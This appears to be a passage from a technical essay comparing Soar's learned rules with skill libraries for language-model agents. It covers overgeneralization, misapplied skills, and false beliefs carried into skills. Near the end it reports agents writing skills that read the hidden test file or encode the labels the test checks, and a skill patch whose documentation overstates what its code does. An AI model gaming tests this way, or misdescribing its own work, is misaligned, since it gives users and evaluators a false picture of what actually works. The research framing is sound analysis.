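Unlinking and preselection both save work by ignoring most of the library most of the time. Unlinking ignores a rule only while at least one of its conditions can't be met, so Doorenbos could prove that unlinking never changes which rules match. Preselection ignores a skill because its description seems irrelevant, and that judgement can be wrong.

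Soar's matcher also tested every rule, and every rule that matched fired, whether there were 1,000 others or 100,000. An agent, however, has to stop its work and decide to open a skill, and it does so less often when it has more skill descriptions in its context.

The older problem was easier to notice because a user could see that Soar was taking longer. An agent that overlooks a skill carries on without it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, even the largest library lengthened the runs only slightly, and an agent that failed a task gave no sign that the library contained the instructions it needed. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend recording which skills an agent opens, as well as whether it succeeds.

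## Are skills applied where they do not hold?

Soar's matcher found every rule whose conditions held, but the conditions themselves could be wrong. A chunk with a missing condition fires in situations it doesn't fit, and Soar then skips the reasoning that would have led to a different answer. Soar's developers John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell described this problem in a 1986 workshop paper, *Overgeneralization during knowledge compilation in Soar*, and the current Soar manual lists several ways it can still happen.

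The manual defines a chunk as correct if it produces exactly the result that Soar would have reached in the substate without it. A chunk is over-general if it can fire in situations where Soar would never have done that reasoning.

### From a correct trace to a faulty rule

Suppose Soar has to choose a block as the base of a tower. It opens a substate for the decision, where two rules apply:

- *Marking rule:* if a block is cracked, mark it as unsafe in the substate.
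- *Recommending rule:* if a tower needs a base, a block is wide, and the substate has no mark calling that block unsafe, recommend the block.

Block A is wide and has no cracks, so the marking rule doesn't fire. The recommending rule fires, and the substate returns a recommendation of block A.

Soar now works backwards from the recommendation. The recommending rule tested that a tower needs a base and that A is wide. Both are facts about the original state, so both become conditions of the chunk. The rule also tested that the substate contained no mark. If there had been a mark, Soar would have traced it back to the conditions of the rule that created it. But no rule creates an absence, so Soar has nothing to trace and ignores the test. The chunk is "if a tower needs a base and block X is wide, recommend X".

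Later, Soar comes across block B, which is wide and cracked. Without the chunk, the marking rule would fire and Soar would not recommend B, but the chunk makes Soar recommend it immediately. Every step in the original trace was valid, but the trace contains no test for cracks because the only rule that tests for them did not fire.

A programmer can avoid this by having the recommending rule check the original state directly for a crack, since Soar can copy that kind of negative test into a chunk. Soar also has an optional filter that prevents learning from any substate that tested for a local absence. The filter is off by default because many such tests are harmless, and in some agents they are so common that it would prevent all learning.

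### What else the trace leaves out

Rules that rank options can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot controlled by Soar faces a locked door. It can try its keys or call a locksmith, and a rule ranks the locksmith last. None of the keys fits, so the robot calls the locksmith. By default, Soar doesn't trace the preferences behind a choice, so the chunk it learns may be "if the door is locked, call a locksmith". That chunk would fire even when the robot has the right key.

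Soar's designers originally expected preferences to affect how fast a search went, but not whether its result was correct. In practice, programmers sometimes put part of the test for a correct result into the preferences. Leaving these preferences out of a chunk can therefore make it wrong as well as slow to match. An optional setting makes Soar trace the relevant preferences too, which makes chunks more specific.

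Soar also has long-term memories for facts and past events. If it recalls a fact directly into a substate, it treats the fact as local and doesn't make it a condition of the chunk. Some programmers exploit this when they teach an agent by instruction. The agent recalls the instruction into the substate, so the resulting chunk works without the instruction. But the chunk can omit other conditions the same way, so the programmer has to add explicit tests of the original state.

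A result may also depend on Soar having tried every option. Soar can detect this by reaching a further impasse, but the impasse isn't a fact about the original state, so the chunk would have no conditions and Soar rejects it. Soar still keeps the result, however, and a later chunk built on that result will omit the requirement that Soar had tried everything else.

Soar can detect some cases where a chunk might be unreliable. For example, it doesn't build a chunk if it made a random choice in the substate, because the same reasoning could have produced a different result.

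### Rules that are too specific

The opposite fault is *over-specialization*, in which a chunk has conditions it doesn't need. The subtraction rules of Soar 9.4, each tied to particular digits, were an extreme case. The newer version still over-specializes some chunks to keep them correct. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another returns the total only if it is less than 5. Soar's rule language cannot express "the sum of X and Y is less than 5" as a condition, so the chunk keeps the numbers from the example, such as 1 and 3, and doesn't apply to 2 and 2.

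Soar recovers easily from a chunk that is too specific. If the chunk doesn't fire, Soar reaches an impasse, works out the answer again and learns another chunk. An over-general chunk fires where it shouldn't, so Soar reaches no impasse and doesn't repeat the reasoning that would have given the right answer. The absence of an impasse when a chunk fires is also what keeps Soar from learning duplicate chunks.

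### The masking effect

A stored solution can also work but be worse than the one the problem solver would have found without it. *On Masking Effect* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1993) studied this with Soar agents in Groundworld, a simulated landscape with walls that block movement and sight. One agent tries to reach a destination while another tries to catch it.

When the pursuer comes into view, the evader uses a map to plan a route to a hiding place behind a wall, and Soar stores the plan in chunks. Later the evader is in a similar position, but with a closer hiding place. The chunks apply, so it goes to the more distant one. It still escapes, but it loses time. Without the chunks, it would have planned a route to the closer place, so the stored solution has *masked* a better one.

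In another example, the evader plans a long route without knowing where the pursuer is. On a later trip it has already met the pursuer and knows its position, so it could plan a detour. But the old route still matches, so the evader takes it and runs into the pursuer. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people, called *Einstellung*, since the 1940s.

Tambe and Rosenbloom classify masking as over-generality that affects the quality of a solution rather than its correctness. This makes it hard to repair. Many systems corrected a faulty rule after it caused a failure, but a plan that is merely inferior doesn't fail, so nothing triggers the correction. Adding the missing conditions in advance isn't practical either. For the long route, the evader would have to work out every position from which the pursuer could intercept it, and a chunk with all those conditions could take a lot of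 computation to match.

Tambe and Rosenbloom therefore had the evader check a plan after retrieving it. A quick test raised an alarm if the evader knew the pursuer's position. The evader then simulated the old plan to see whether the pursuer would intercept it on the way, and made a new plan only if so. For the longest of five routes, making a new plan took 340 simulation cycles. Simulating the old plan took 30 cycles if it was still good and 11 if it was not, so the simulation saved 310 cycles when the alarm was false and wasted 11 when it was real. The simulation was worthwhile unless the quick test was right more than about 96% of the time, and the test was much less accurate than that.

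### Where a skill's scope comes from

A skill's scope depends partly on a guess in its description and partly on assumptions in its instructions or code. Suppose a skill is described as "cleans up sales data", and its script reads every date in the American order, month first. Given a European spreadsheet, the script would read 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April, possibly without an error. The description doesn't mention the date order, and the skill's author may not have noticed the assumption.

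Jiang and colleagues used a typical procedure for writing skills. They gave a model records of five attempts at the same task and had it fill in a template with headings such as "Use This Skill When" and "Preconditions". They prompted it to make the skill general enough for similar tasks, but with records from only one task, it had no direct evidence of where the skill would stop working.

A chunk has one set of conditions, which can be too weak or too strong. A skill's description influences when an agent opens it, while its instructions and code determine what it offers the agent. A skill can therefore have both a description that is too broad and contents that are too narrow, as the sales-data skill does.

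### Tasks that only resemble a skill's subject

Han and colleagues tested whether models leave a skill unused when it doesn't apply. They wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't need its procedure. For example, a skill might contain instructions for securing a web service, while the task is only to list the service's parts. They gave the tasks to six models in Claude Code and recorded whether each model opened the skill.

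All six models made the same choice on 44 of the tasks. They all left the skill closed when the request contained an obvious mismatch, such as the name of a different software framework. They all opened it for some requests to write a document on the skill's general subject, even though the document didn't require the procedure. The models differed on nine tasks, including release notes, an inventory note and a market overview. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill in seven of these, GLM-5.1 in two, and the other three models in none.

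The models that used relevant skills best tended to be worse at avoiding irrelevant ones. Han and colleagues conclude that following a skill and deciding whether to open it are separate abilities, but the comparison covers only six models. There is also a simpler explanation, since a model that rarely opens any skill will avoid most irrelevant ones without needing good judgement. In the main experiment in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 opened relevant skills in about 97% of runs, and GLM-5.1 in only 32%.

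Opening an irrelevant skill is also a fairly minor mistake. It adds tokens to the prompt, but the model may still disregard instructions that don't fit the task. The test didn't measure what the models did after opening one.

### How often agents misapply a skill

Jiang and colleagues examined what happened during the task by comparing 528 sets of three runs. In each set, one agent worked without stored experience, one had cleaned-up records of earlier attempts in its prompt, and one had a skill written from the same records. A language model then read all three runs and labeled each with the main reason it succeeded or failed.

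| Outcome or main cause of failure | No stored experience | Earlier records | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1% | 55.7% | 61.7% |
| Error in carrying out or checking the work | 37.3% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Skill guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Limit of ability or safety rule | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The runs with skills had far fewer errors in the work itself, such as a broken setup or the wrong output format. But the judge blamed a misapplied or ignored skill in 10.0% of these runs (about 53), which is about a quarter of their failures. In many of these cases, the skill's advice was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition or kept an assumption that no longer held.

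In their summary, Jiang and colleagues name brittle assumptions, incompatible contexts and insufficient adaptation as reasons skills fail, but they don't count these separately. The 10% figure also includes runs where an agent ignored good advice, so by the judge's labels, fewer than 10% of runs failed mainly because the agent applied a skill where it didn't hold.

The labels are not very reliable. In the runs without stored experience, the judge blamed skill guidance in 0.8% and credited a skill with success in another 10.4%, though those agents received no skills. Each run also received only one label, and some runs counted as misapplied skills might have failed through a coding error anyway, so the table doesn't show how many tasks an agent lost because of its skill.

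The experiment may also understate the problem, because the agents used each skill on the same task that had produced it. The file paths, tools and requirements were therefore the ones the skill's author had seen. On a new task, a skill's hidden assumptions are more likely to be wrong.

### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

An agent could also follow stored material too closely. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with memories of past tasks instead of skills. Each memory contained a task and the agent's output for it, and the agent retrieved the memories most similar to its current task as examples. The three agents tested ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one predicted the path a self-driving car should take, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices.

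The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following* and found similar patterns with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. For instance, two nearly identical traffic scenes require nearly the same path, whether or not the agent has seen an example.

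A controlled comparison with the driving agent provides better evidence. The researchers used the same tasks and retrieved the same examples in both versions, but in one they replaced the agent's own past answers with the correct paths. A performance gap appeared immediately. Since only the stored answers differed, they must have caused the gap, which means the agent was not solving each scene entirely afresh.

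But the agents did not follow every example. Some stored tasks closely resembled new ones, yet the agent's output was quite different from the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*, and they suspect that these examples give so little guidance that the agent has to fall back on its own reasoning. They deleted memories that had been followed by poor results on several tasks, as judged against the correct answers. Many of the deleted memories were of this kind, and the success rate rose by about one to four percentage points, depending on the agent. So an example can apparently be a poor guide even when the agent doesn't copy it.

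The results may not fully carry over to skills. A memory is a single worked example with no statement of where it applies, whereas a skill usually contains general instructions and some description of its purpose. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than the models that now run coding agents. But a skill that contains a complete worked example could lead an agent to copy it in the same way.

### Can a model decline or adapt a skill?

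A language model, however, reads a skill before using it, so it can notice that the instructions are for an older version of a program, skip a step or ignore the skill. A chunk, by contrast, fires whenever its conditions hold. Tambe and Rosenbloom could make Soar reconsider a stored plan, but they had to design the checks for hiding and route planning themselves. A model can at least attempt such a check on any skill.

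Some evidence supports this reply. Jiang and colleagues gave agents a whole pool of skills. As the pool grew, the agents opened many irrelevant skills, but their success rate hardly fell, even when those skills were similar to the right one. It would probably have fallen much further if the agents had followed every skill they opened. But the right skill was always in the pool, so this doesn't show what an agent does when the only skill available almost fits the task.

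In one of their examples, a model adapted general advice to speed up an online shop's checkout page, which requested a user's account, some settings and then the user's profile. The advice in the skill was to run independent requests in parallel and to start a dependent request as soon as the data it needed had arrived. The profile request needed only the account, so the agent started it without waiting for the settings. The page took about 0.71 seconds, within the limit of 0.8. An agent with only the earlier records waited for both the account and the settings, and failed because its page took 0.92 seconds. The first agent succeeded in part because the skill covered requests that were only partly dependent. If the skill had been only "run requests in parallel", the agent would have had to work out for itself how to handle them.

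Evidence also suggests that models often depart from a skill for no good reason. Han and colleagues measured how much of the prescribed procedure models carried out after opening a skill that fit the task. No model scored above 64% in either harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 49% in Codex. So a model that skips steps in an unsuitable skill may not be exercising judgement.

Following part of a procedure may be worse than having no skill. Han and colleagues compared each of 779 runs in which a model had opened the right skill with a run by the same model on the same task without a library. They scored each run with a skill by how well the model followed the procedure and avoided forbidden operations. When this score was below about 0.5, models completed less of the task than they did without skills, and when it was higher, they completed more. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can commit to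 a skill's tools or file format, fail to finish the procedure, and produce something that meets neither the skill's requirements nor the user's.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason, such as a program that won't install, can leave both the procedure and the task unfinished. Still, the result suggests that adapting a skill is harder than deciding whether to use it.

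The reply is therefore partly right. Models can evidently read many irrelevant skills without succeeding much less often, and they sometimes adapt a good one well. But neither group of researchers measured how often a model that read an unsuitable skill correctly rejected it.

### Are skills more often too specific?

In tests by Han and colleagues, agents failed to open any skill far more often than they chose a wrong one, and many items in other libraries were never reused. Some of this is due to poor retrieval or unrelated tasks, but the public skills written for a single project suggest that skills are often too detailed.

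It's hard to say exactly how much more common it is for skills to go unused than to be misapplied, because researchers count unused skills as a share of the library and misapplied skills as a share of runs.

The two faults can also occur together. In the SEAR robot experiments, GPT-5.6-sol did worse with its own library of object-specific recipes than with no library, and it kept adjusting those recipes in scenes they didn't fit. In Soar, such specific recipes would have been fairly harmless, because a chunk that tests for one particular object doesn't fire for another. The robot's skills had the object-specific details in their code but no condition that prevented the model from using them elsewhere.

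This changes how to repair an over-specific item. Soar's developers could make a chunk more general by removing unnecessary conditions. The author of a skill may have to remove details from the code and also add limits to the description. Shortening the description to make the skill look more general would only encourage agents to open it for tasks its code can't handle.

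## Do an agent's false beliefs get built into its skills?

Soar can learn an over-general chunk from true knowledge, because the trace may leave out a condition. A learner can also store a bad rule despite recording every condition faithfully, if one of the facts behind the rule was false. In explanation-based learning, those facts come from the domain theory, and one successful example can't confirm all of them. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird et al., 1990) points out that the method needs a complete and correct domain theory.

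### How a false fact gets into a rule

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) gives the example of a program that learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. Under the program's theory, an object's weight is its volume times its density, an end table weighs 5 units, and stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter than the lower one. Given a light box on an end table, the program proves that the box weighs less than 5 units and is therefore lighter than the table. It learns roughly this rule: "if the volume of X times its density is less than 5, and Y is an end table, X is safe to stack on Y".

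The weight of 5 is only a default, a typical value that the program assumes. Suppose one end table weighs 2 and the program has to decide whether to put a box weighing 4 on it. If it reasoned from the theory, it would have to establish the table's weight, and a measurement could then correct the default. The learned rule skips this step and approves the box. Correcting the default in the theory wouldn't fix the rule, because the rule now contains the number 5 too.

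Mitchell and colleagues distinguished three kinds of imperfect theory. An *incomplete* theory lacks something the proof needs. If the program knew nothing about the weight of tables, it could not explain the example and would learn nothing from it. An *intractable* theory contains enough information, but the proof would take too long. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move wins, but working through every continuation is infeasible. An *inconsistent* theory leads to contradictory conclusions, such as two different weights for the same table, one from the default and one from its volume and density. Later researchers often use the broader term *incorrect* for a theory that contains a false statement, whether or not anything contradicts it.

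A learner with an incomplete or intractable theory often learns no rule. An incorrect theory is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and the resulting rule looks like a correct one. In Soar, the new chunk then bypasses the reasoning that might have revealed the false belief.

### How Soar can recover from a bad chunk

Soar could not directly edit a faulty chunk. In *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, Laird (1988) proposed correcting Soar's decisions without changing its long-term knowledge.

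Suppose a chunk creates a preference for a bad move. If something makes Soar reconsider, it can open a substate, work out that the move is bad and return a result that rejects it. Chunking turns this result into a second chunk. The next time the situation arises, both chunks fire, but the rejection overrides the preference, so Soar drops the move. The old chunk stays in memory but no longer determines the choice. Without changing Soar's architecture, Laird demonstrated recovery from incorrect control knowledge, which guides the choice between moves, and described extensions to all other types of incorrect knowledge.

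But something still has to make Soar reconsider, because the old chunk prevents an impasse. Soar also needs new information, since it will probably reach the same conclusion if it reconsiders the move using the same false fact. Laird et al. supplied that information through outside guidance, in a task where a robot arm moved real blocks in view of a camera. Soar still learned only by chunking, but the guidance allowed it to correct and extend its domain theory.

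### What an agent takes for granted

A language-model agent has no written domain theory. It relies on beliefs its model acquired in training and on feedback from its environment. Nobody can list all of those beliefs, and the model can write a skill without proving anything first. But an agent that tries out a procedure can discover that a belief is false, which a proof from the same beliefs would not reveal.

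Voyager describes several of GPT-4's false beliefs in its limitations section. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword or chestplate, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time. In its programs, it tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game does not accept, and it sometimes called functions that did not exist.

Most of these errors were unlikely to enter the library. A furnace won't burn cobblestone, and the code interpreter rejects a call to a missing function, so the main result was wasted attempts.

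Voyager's critic also made mistakes. It once failed to recognize that spider string in the player's inventory meant the player had beaten a spider. Such an error keeps a working program out of the library. The opposite error, approving a program that had failed, would do more harm because later programs could call the faulty one. Since GPT-4 was both the critic and the writer of the programs, the critic probably shared many of the false beliefs built into them.

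### Skills written before any attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that a model wrote without first trying to solve the task, which is close to learning from a domain theory alone. In one session, an agent read the task, inspected the files as needed and wrote skills, under instructions not to solve the task. An agent in a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The researchers compared the results with runs that used no skills and runs that used human-curated ones.

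| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. These figures come from an edition with 87 tasks. The loss was much smaller in an earlier edition, for which *SoK* (2026) gives an average of 1.3 percentage points over seven combinations of agent and model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because both the models and the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which also uses an 87-task edition, found that 79 of the 87 tasks were also in an earlier set of 86, though some of these have different instructions, skills or environments.

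Li and colleagues closely examined a few runs, chosen for extreme differences between conditions. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan in a file format that does not record units. The self-generated skill contained a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script converted them accordingly. In both runs they examined, the agent used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although every other step was correct. The curated skill contained a warning not to assume millimetres.

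The benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept the millimetre reading too, so the belief was at least defensible. Still, the case shows how an assumption can become harder to notice once it is part of a script. The agents with the skill were given a unit that an agent working from scratch would have had to choose.

In another case, the agent had to measure vital signs from radar data. The self-generated script had such loose limits for a plausible result that it failed to flag its implausible output. The script also lacked a cross-check that the curated skill included.

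False beliefs explain only part of the loss. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs the researchers examined, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills. Unread skills can't have misled the agents, so they don't explain why these two agents scored 11 points lower than without skills. Either the skills did harm in other runs, or the runs with skills differed from the baseline in some other way. Claude Code had a different problem because it wrote the skills and attempted the task in the same trial. On one task, the trial ended while it was still writing a skill, although it had already produced a correct answer in a temporary file.

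The curated skills were also unusually good. Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter on their own quality scale. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. An agent that downloads an ordinary skill may therefore improve much less than the gains in the table.

### Skills written from failed runs

An agent that has already tried a task has more information to draw on, but some of its attempts may have failed. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the failed attempts matter. They selected tasks that an agent solved only some of the time and collected both successful and failed runs. They had a model write each skill from five runs of one task, in every mixture from five successes to five failures, and tested the skill on the same task. Two of their benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench-Pro, consist of command-line tasks. The table shows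 success rates for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent and benchmark | No prior experience | Skill from 5 successes | 3 successes, 2 failures | 1 success, 4 failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
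| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 74.6% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 46.2% |

In all six settings, skills from five successful runs raised the success rate and skills from five failed runs lowered it. Failed runs show what the agent tried but not what would have worked, so the model has to infer that from its own beliefs, which may be the ones that caused the failures.

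A lower success rate doesn't prove that a skill contained false advice, because extra text alone can lower it. When Jiang and colleagues put cleaned-up records of five successful runs directly into Codex's prompt on Terminal-Bench 2, its success rate fell to 44.5%. However, the model wrote all the skills with the same template, and those from successful runs helped in every setting, so the contents of the runs must have made a large difference.

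A single successful run often provided most of the benefit. For Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, replacing one of the five failures with a success raised the rate from 51.6% to 71.0%, and replacing the other four added less than five points. Across the six settings, the first success accounted for roughly half to four-fifths of the difference between five failures and five successes. One complete solution may be enough for the model to identify the errors in the other attempts.

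The pattern is weakest for Gemini on Terminal-Bench-Pro, where skills from five successes raised the rate by only about 11 points and skills from two or three successes left it below the baseline. Each of these Gemini figures comes from 130 runs, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. In four of the other five settings, the rate also fell unevenly as failures replaced successes. For example, Codex did better on SkillsBench with skills from two successes (70.8%) than with skills from four (61.7%).

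The experiment tested each skill only on the task it came from, so it can't show how much a faulty skill would harm other tasks, and it probably overstates how well the good skills would work elsewhere.

### Can a model tell which runs failed?

In the main experiment, the model that wrote the skills knew which runs had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues repeated it without this information. These are the results for Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, where the success rate without prior experience was 59.4%:

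| Runs used to write the skill | Outcomes shown | Outcomes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 78.1% | 58.7% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 71.0% | 55.5% |
| 5 failures | 51.6% | 38.7% |

Withholding the outcomes made no real difference when the mixture contained at most one failed run, but it lowered performance by 13 to 19 points when there were two or more. The model apparently often treated failed runs as good examples. Codex also did worse without the outcomes on the other two benchmarks whenever the mixture contained at least two failures.

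Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Without the outcomes, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 79.2% to 42.3% even when all five runs had succeeded, so mistaking a failure for a success can't be the reason. This is a clear exception to Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that withholding outcomes has little effect when all the runs succeeded. The prompt without outcomes also asked the model to infer likely failure patterns, so it may have come up with warnings that the successful runs did not justify. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini sometimes did better without the outcomes.

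Feedback on the result helped a great deal, at least for Codex. The skill's author needed to know that an attempt had failed, and often couldn't tell from the record of the attempt alone.

### When later tasks inherit an error

SkillFlow's agents carried their libraries from one task to the next, so an early error could spread. Zhao and colleagues found that once a model wrote an incorrect skill, its later attempts at tasks in the same family often had the same flaw. They suggest that a model has difficulty escaping its earlier logic.

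The models saw the automatic checker's feedback after each task and were instructed to trust test results over the agent's own account. Most could write some kind of skill. They differed more in whether they could recognize that a skill was wrong, revise it and do better on later tasks.

Zhao and colleagues base these conclusions on reading the runs and comparing models. They did not count inherited errors, so it is unknown how many of GPT 5.3 Codex's ten lost tasks those errors caused. Because that model relied heavily on one skill per family, a single mistake could have affected almost every later task.

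One successful repair came from Opus 4.6, which had to fill a workbook about hospital beds with formulas using openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. During the task, it discovered that openpyxl writes formulas into a file without calculating them, so a program that reads the stored results finds empty cells. It also found that inserting the results into the file more than once could destroy the formulas. It then added a script and a warning to insert all the results in a single pass.

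But the patch, which Zhao and colleagues print in full, also introduced a false statement. The script's documentation lists lookups, arithmetic and statistics as formulas it can evaluate, but the code evaluates only formulas that simply refer to another cell, such as "=B12", and skips the rest. In a workbook with both kinds, the script reports how many results it has inserted and leaves the complex cells without any. The skill includes a later step to check that every formula has a stored result, so a careful agent would notice. An agent that relied on the documentation could run into the original problem again.

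Text is much easier to correct than a chunk, because a model can delete a false sentence, whereas Laird had to have Soar learn a second chunk that overrode the first. But the model needs some sign that the sentence is false, and SkillFlow shows that even with that sign it may not make the right correction.

Replacing the model with a better one doesn't correct the library either. The new model may no longer treat a scan as being in millimetres, but the old script will still convert the units. Similarly, in the end table example, correcting the default weight in the theory left the learned rule unchanged. The new model might detect the mistake if it reads the script, but it could also run the script without reading it.

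### Errors that pass the tests

Some false beliefs become obvious as soon as an agent acts on them. For example, a program that calls a missing function stops with an error message. But the script for the 3D scan ran without errors, and only a test that already contained the expected mass revealed the mistaken unit conversion. Someone who uses an agent because they don't know the mass can't check the result this way.

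The available checks depend partly on how the agent stores a skill. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists unit tests and trial runs as typical checks for stored code. Lessons written in ordinary language can usually be checked only indirectly, such as by whether later tasks go better. A SKILL.md folder can contain both, so its script may pass a test while a false sentence in its instructions goes unchecked.

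Other errors pass even a good test of success because they make a skill slower without making it fail. Suppose GPT-4 believed that a crafting table in Minecraft takes eight planks, when it really takes four. A program based on this belief would collect eight planks and make the table, and the critic would rightly approve it. Every later program that called it would then waste time collecting extra wood.

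A model can also be wrong about why something worked. Suppose an agent changes three settings on a server and restarts it, and the server starts working. Only the restart mattered, but the new skill includes all four steps. An explanation-based learner with a correct domain theory would leave out the settings, because its proof would not use them. A language model has to judge from the record which steps mattered, and a passing test doesn't show that any were unnecessary. On another server, changing one of those settings might cause a fault.

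SkillsBench and SkillFlow can't show how often false beliefs get built into skills, because both count a task as solved if the agent's result passes the tests. An experimenter could look for these beliefs by removing one step of a skill at a time, or by testing the skill on new tasks where the suspected belief would affect the result.

Sometimes the test leads the model to store the wrong lesson. The clearest success for a self-generated skill in SkillsBench came from a task to repair a web application. The model wrote the skill in the environment where the test would later run, and the skill named the faulty components and every label the test would check. Claude Code passed with this skill and failed with the curated one, but the instructions would be useless for any other application. Opus 4.6's spreadsheet skill has a milder form of the same fault. Its first step is to search the computer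 for the test file and read it before writing any formulas, but an ordinary workbook doesn't come with a test file.

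## What changes when the learned component is code or text?

A false assumption in a script takes effect every time the script runs, while the same assumption in a written instruction takes effect only if a model acts on it.

### One task in three forms

Suppose a company regularly needs a copy of its order list without duplicate rows, saved as CSV, a plain-text table format. A rule learner might store the procedure as two rules:

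- If the goal is a clean export of table T, and two rows of T are identical, prefer deleting one of them.
- If the goal is a clean export of table T, and no two rows of T are identical, prefer saving T as CSV.

An agent that stores programs might write a function:

```
def export_clean(source, target):
    table = read_table(source)
    table = remove_duplicates(table)
    save_csv(table, target)
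```

And a written skill might contain the sentence "Remove duplicate rows, then save a copy as CSV."

| | Rules | Function | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it applies? | The matcher | The model, before calling it | The model, before opening it and again at each step |
| Is its use compulsory? | Yes, if the conditions hold | No, but a call runs the whole function | No |
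| What supports its correctness? | Its derivation from a solved problem | A test run, if there was one | The author's judgement and later results |
| What if something it depends on changes? | It stops matching or fires wrongly | It stops with an error or gives a wrong result | The model may adapt it or follow it anyway |

The survey *SoK* defines a skill as having an applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of the agent's goal and observations. Each of the two rules has such a condition in its if-part. But for the function and the sentence, the model has to judge whether each applies to a request to "tidy up the March orders for the accountant".

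Compulsory use is a drawback in unusual cases. If a customer really placed the same order twice, the rules and the function both delete one of the orders. A model that follows the sentence may detect the problem and request clarification, but it may also skip the step of removing duplicates, which the function always runs.

Testing also differs between the two forms. Anyone can run the function on a sample file and inspect the output. Testing the sentence requires a model to follow it, so the result depends on the model as well as the sentence.

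Suppose the company's software starts adding the time of export to every row, so that no two rows are identical. The function still runs without an error but removes nothing. The first rule stops matching, the second fires, and Soar exports the duplicates. A model that reads the sentence might notice that the rows differ only in the new column. If the company changes its file format instead, the function will probably stop with an error, which at least makes the problem obvious.

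*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists versioning, testing and maintaining dependencies among the ongoing work that skills containing code require. Skills that combine code with text need the most coordination because the two have to stay consistent. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* classes text as portable between models, and code as portable only between models that can call the same software.

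### Programs compared with written workflows

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared code and text skills on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Its system, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), turns successful attempts into functions that the agent can call like any other action. The text system, from *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), turns successful attempts into written workflows and adds them to the agent's prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7% of tasks without skills, 36.3% with workflows and 40.4% with functions.

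The functions had also passed a test. ASI rewrites the original sequence of clicks to call the new function, cuts everything after the last such call, and has the agent finish the task from there. Without the cut, the agent could replay the final answer and pass the test even if the function did nothing. ASI keeps the function only if a model judges the task solved, the agent called a new function, and every call changed the web page. New functions passed in 15.6% of attempts to add one, while the workflow system added skills 31.4% of the time.

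To separate the effect of the test from that of the format, Wang and colleagues tried four versions on the shopping site:

| What the library stored | How the agent could use it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untested workflows | Read it in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested functions | Read it in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested functions rewritten as text | Read it in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested functions | Call it as an action | 40.1% |

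Tested text came within about a point of tested code, so the ability to run a skill accounts for little of the 7.5-point gap between the first and last versions. Testing probably accounts for much of it. But the tested text had started out as functions, and writing a function forces the author to decide where a procedure starts and ends. Some of the untested workflows mixed separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list. The experiment can't separate the benefit of testing from that of clearer boundaries between procedures.

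Callable functions had a clearer advantage on long tasks. In one, the agent had to update a customer's billing and shipping addresses. It ran out of its 50 steps without skills, needed 27 with written workflows, and needed 4 with functions. Such a function works much like a macro-operator.

A learned function is also as rigid as a macro. ASI had learned a function that sorted products by choosing from a drop-down menu, but Target's real website opens a sidebar instead, so the function was useless there. ASI's search function still worked. The agents often noticed such incompatibilities and rarely tried to call the outdated functions, whereas a planner would have to rule out an unsuitable macro by testing its preconditions.

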